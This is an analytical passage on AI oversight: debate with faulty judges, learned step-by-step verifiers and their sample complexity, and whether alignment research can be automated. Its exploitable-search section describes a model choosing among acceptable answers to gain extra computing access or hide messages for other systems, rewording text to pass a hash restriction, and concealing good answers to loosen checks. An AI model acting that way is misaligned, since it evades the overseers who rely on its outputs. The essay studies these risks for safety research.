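Lechner and colleagues prove that for every constant d above 1, in some cases the best learner makes at most d mistakes if all verdicts are right, but k wrong verdicts force every learner to make on the order of d · k mistakes. A wrong verdict can appear to rule out the true judge, so a learner that eliminates judges one by one may have to start again.

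In ordinary online learning, the learner sees a label after each prediction, and k wrong labels do much less damage. The number of mistakes is at most about

k + √(k · L) + L,

where L measures how hard the rule is to learn. Take d and L to be 20 and let 50 of 10,000 verdicts or labels be wrong. Leaving out constant factors, the debaters make about 1,000 mistakes and the ordinary learner about 100. An error rate of 0.5% in the verdicts thus becomes 10% in the debaters' answers but only 1% in the ordinary learner's.

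These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that debates between language models behave this way. But the theorem rules out a general guarantee that a mostly reliable judge produces a mostly reliable model.

Competition isn't always the best way to learn. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which opposed debaters can't learn at all, while cooperating debaters make only a constant number of mistakes. A cooperating Responder raises objections to help find the right answer. But this assumes that both debaters are trying to find it, and people use debate because they can't assume that.

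### Verifiers trained on examples

If people can't judge every attempt, a trained model can judge most of them. Irving and colleagues proposed this for debates, with human judges supplying the training data. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) works out how much data a learned verifier needs to check reasoning step by step.

The easiest case uses a random collection of correct and faulty solutions, with the first error marked in each faulty one. Suppose the right verifier is one of |H| candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, any candidate that agrees with

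(1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples makes errors on at most a share ε of new solutions from the same source. For 2^1000 candidates and ε = δ = 1%, this is about 70,000 examples.

This guarantee no longer holds once a model uses the verifier to improve its answers. If the verifier rejects a step, the model can keep trying others until one passes. The solutions it submits may then be very different from those in the verifier's training data.

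Even without such a shift, a small error rate in the verifier can make most of the accepted solutions wrong when correct ones are rare. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000, and the verifier accepts every correct solution but also 1% of the wrong ones. Among 100,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct solutions and 999 wrong ones, so about 91% of the accepted solutions are wrong. With Lean as the checker, the training data would contain only the 100 correct proofs.

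Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal, a verifier that, on most problems, rejects every faulty solution, however the model arrived at it. If the training data include all the approved solutions to each sample problem, and the set of possible steps is finite, the number of problems needed still grows only with ln |H|. But with only one random correct solution per problem, the number can grow in proportion to |H|, which is impractical for 2^1000 candidates.

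A small example shows why correct solutions alone teach so little. Suppose there are 1,000 possible reasoning steps, exactly one of which is invalid, and 1,000 candidate verifiers that each reject a different step. Each training example is a correct solution consisting of one valid step chosen at random. Each new step in the data rules out the candidate that rejects it. After 500 examples, about 600 steps have not appeared, and any of them could be the invalid one. A learner that picks one of the remaining candidates will almost certainly pick one that accepts the invalid step.

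The learner can avoid this by accepting only steps it has seen, but then it rejects about 60% of the correct solutions. To accept 90% of them, it needs about 2,300 examples. Examples of errors are much more informative here, since a single one would identify the invalid step. This gives planted flaws another use, as long as they resemble a model's real errors.

### Choosing among acceptable answers

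When several good solutions exist, even a verifier that never accepts a bad one leaves the model to choose among them. Suppose a research group asks which experiment to run next, and three suggestions are equally sound, but one requires giving the AI system access to more computers. A verifier that judges only scientific merit accepts all three, so a model could consistently pick that one without failing a check.

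Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving called this the exploitable search problem in 2025. UK AISI lists research advice as an example and warns that a model could choose among acceptable answers in ways that leave openings for later attacks or hide messages for other systems. A model with a million acceptable answers can encode about 20 bits in its choice.

One proposed remedy is to accept only answers whose hash starts with certain bits. A 20-bit requirement would leave about one answer in a million. But a model can reword the advice it would have given anyway until the hash fits, since two possible wordings in each of 20 places give about a million versions. The restriction would have to apply to the content instead of the wording, and nobody has a general way to separate the two.

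UK AISI also asks whether one could prove that a model chooses at random among equally good answers. The person setting the restriction has to know how many good answers there are, and a model might hide some to get a looser restriction.

### Is research easier to check than to do?

These problems matter most for plans to have AI systems do alignment research, which aims to make AI reliably do what people intend. Leike's case for such plans depends on the claim that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. A spectator can see who wins a match without being able to play, and a programmer can confirm a reported bug more easily than find it. Leike acknowledges exceptions in cryptography but thinks that evaluation is also easier than generation in alignment research.

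Leike imagines tasks at several levels of difficulty. People can evaluate level-one tasks themselves, level-two tasks with help from an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and so on. A large program is a level-two task if people can't find all its bugs but can confirm each bug the assistant reports. Leike thinks reaching level two would already allow a great deal of useful alignment research.

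He himself objects that training would reward proposals that look good to people, including ones with a hidden fundamental flaw. He adds that it is hard to know which level a task belongs to, and therefore when to trust the assistant.

Leike also argues that if alignment research weren't easier to evaluate than to produce, researchers could never convince one another, and everyone would have to come up with the same ideas independently. Researchers do convince one another, which shows that people can recognize at least some good ideas, but they may still fail to reject bad ones, especially after training has selected ideas for their persuasiveness.

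*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* tries to answer the opposing view, which it attributes to Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky and summarizes as "garbage-in, garbage-out". On this view, people want help from AI because they don't know how to do the research, so a model trained on their judgements will learn their mistakes.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that developers could end up with a convincing safety case for a dangerous system even if no AI system tries to deceive anyone. Before deploying a new system, developers need to estimate the probability that it is secretly working against them. This involves tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

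In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith takes a position between the two. Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and hopes that a large amount of it would make it safer to automate conceptual research later. A commenter on LessWrong replies that the two kinds of research aren't so separate. Some experiments probably don't measure what researchers think they measure, and finding out which ones takes conceptual work.

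The best recent evidence for automation comes from research whose results can be scored numerically. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the work as a test of whether language models can help align themselves.

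In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike lists this problem among several on which researchers can now measure progress. The usual score is the share of a performance gap that a training method recovers. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels but 81% when trained on the weak model's labels, the method has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 70%.

Computing this score requires correct labels, so researchers develop such methods on tasks that have solved examples and hope the methods also work on tasks that have none. Leike suggests that in less measurable areas, people could write criteria for good research, train models to meet them, and revise them whenever the models exploit a gap. But someone has to notice when this happens, and for conceptual research that again depends on human judgement.
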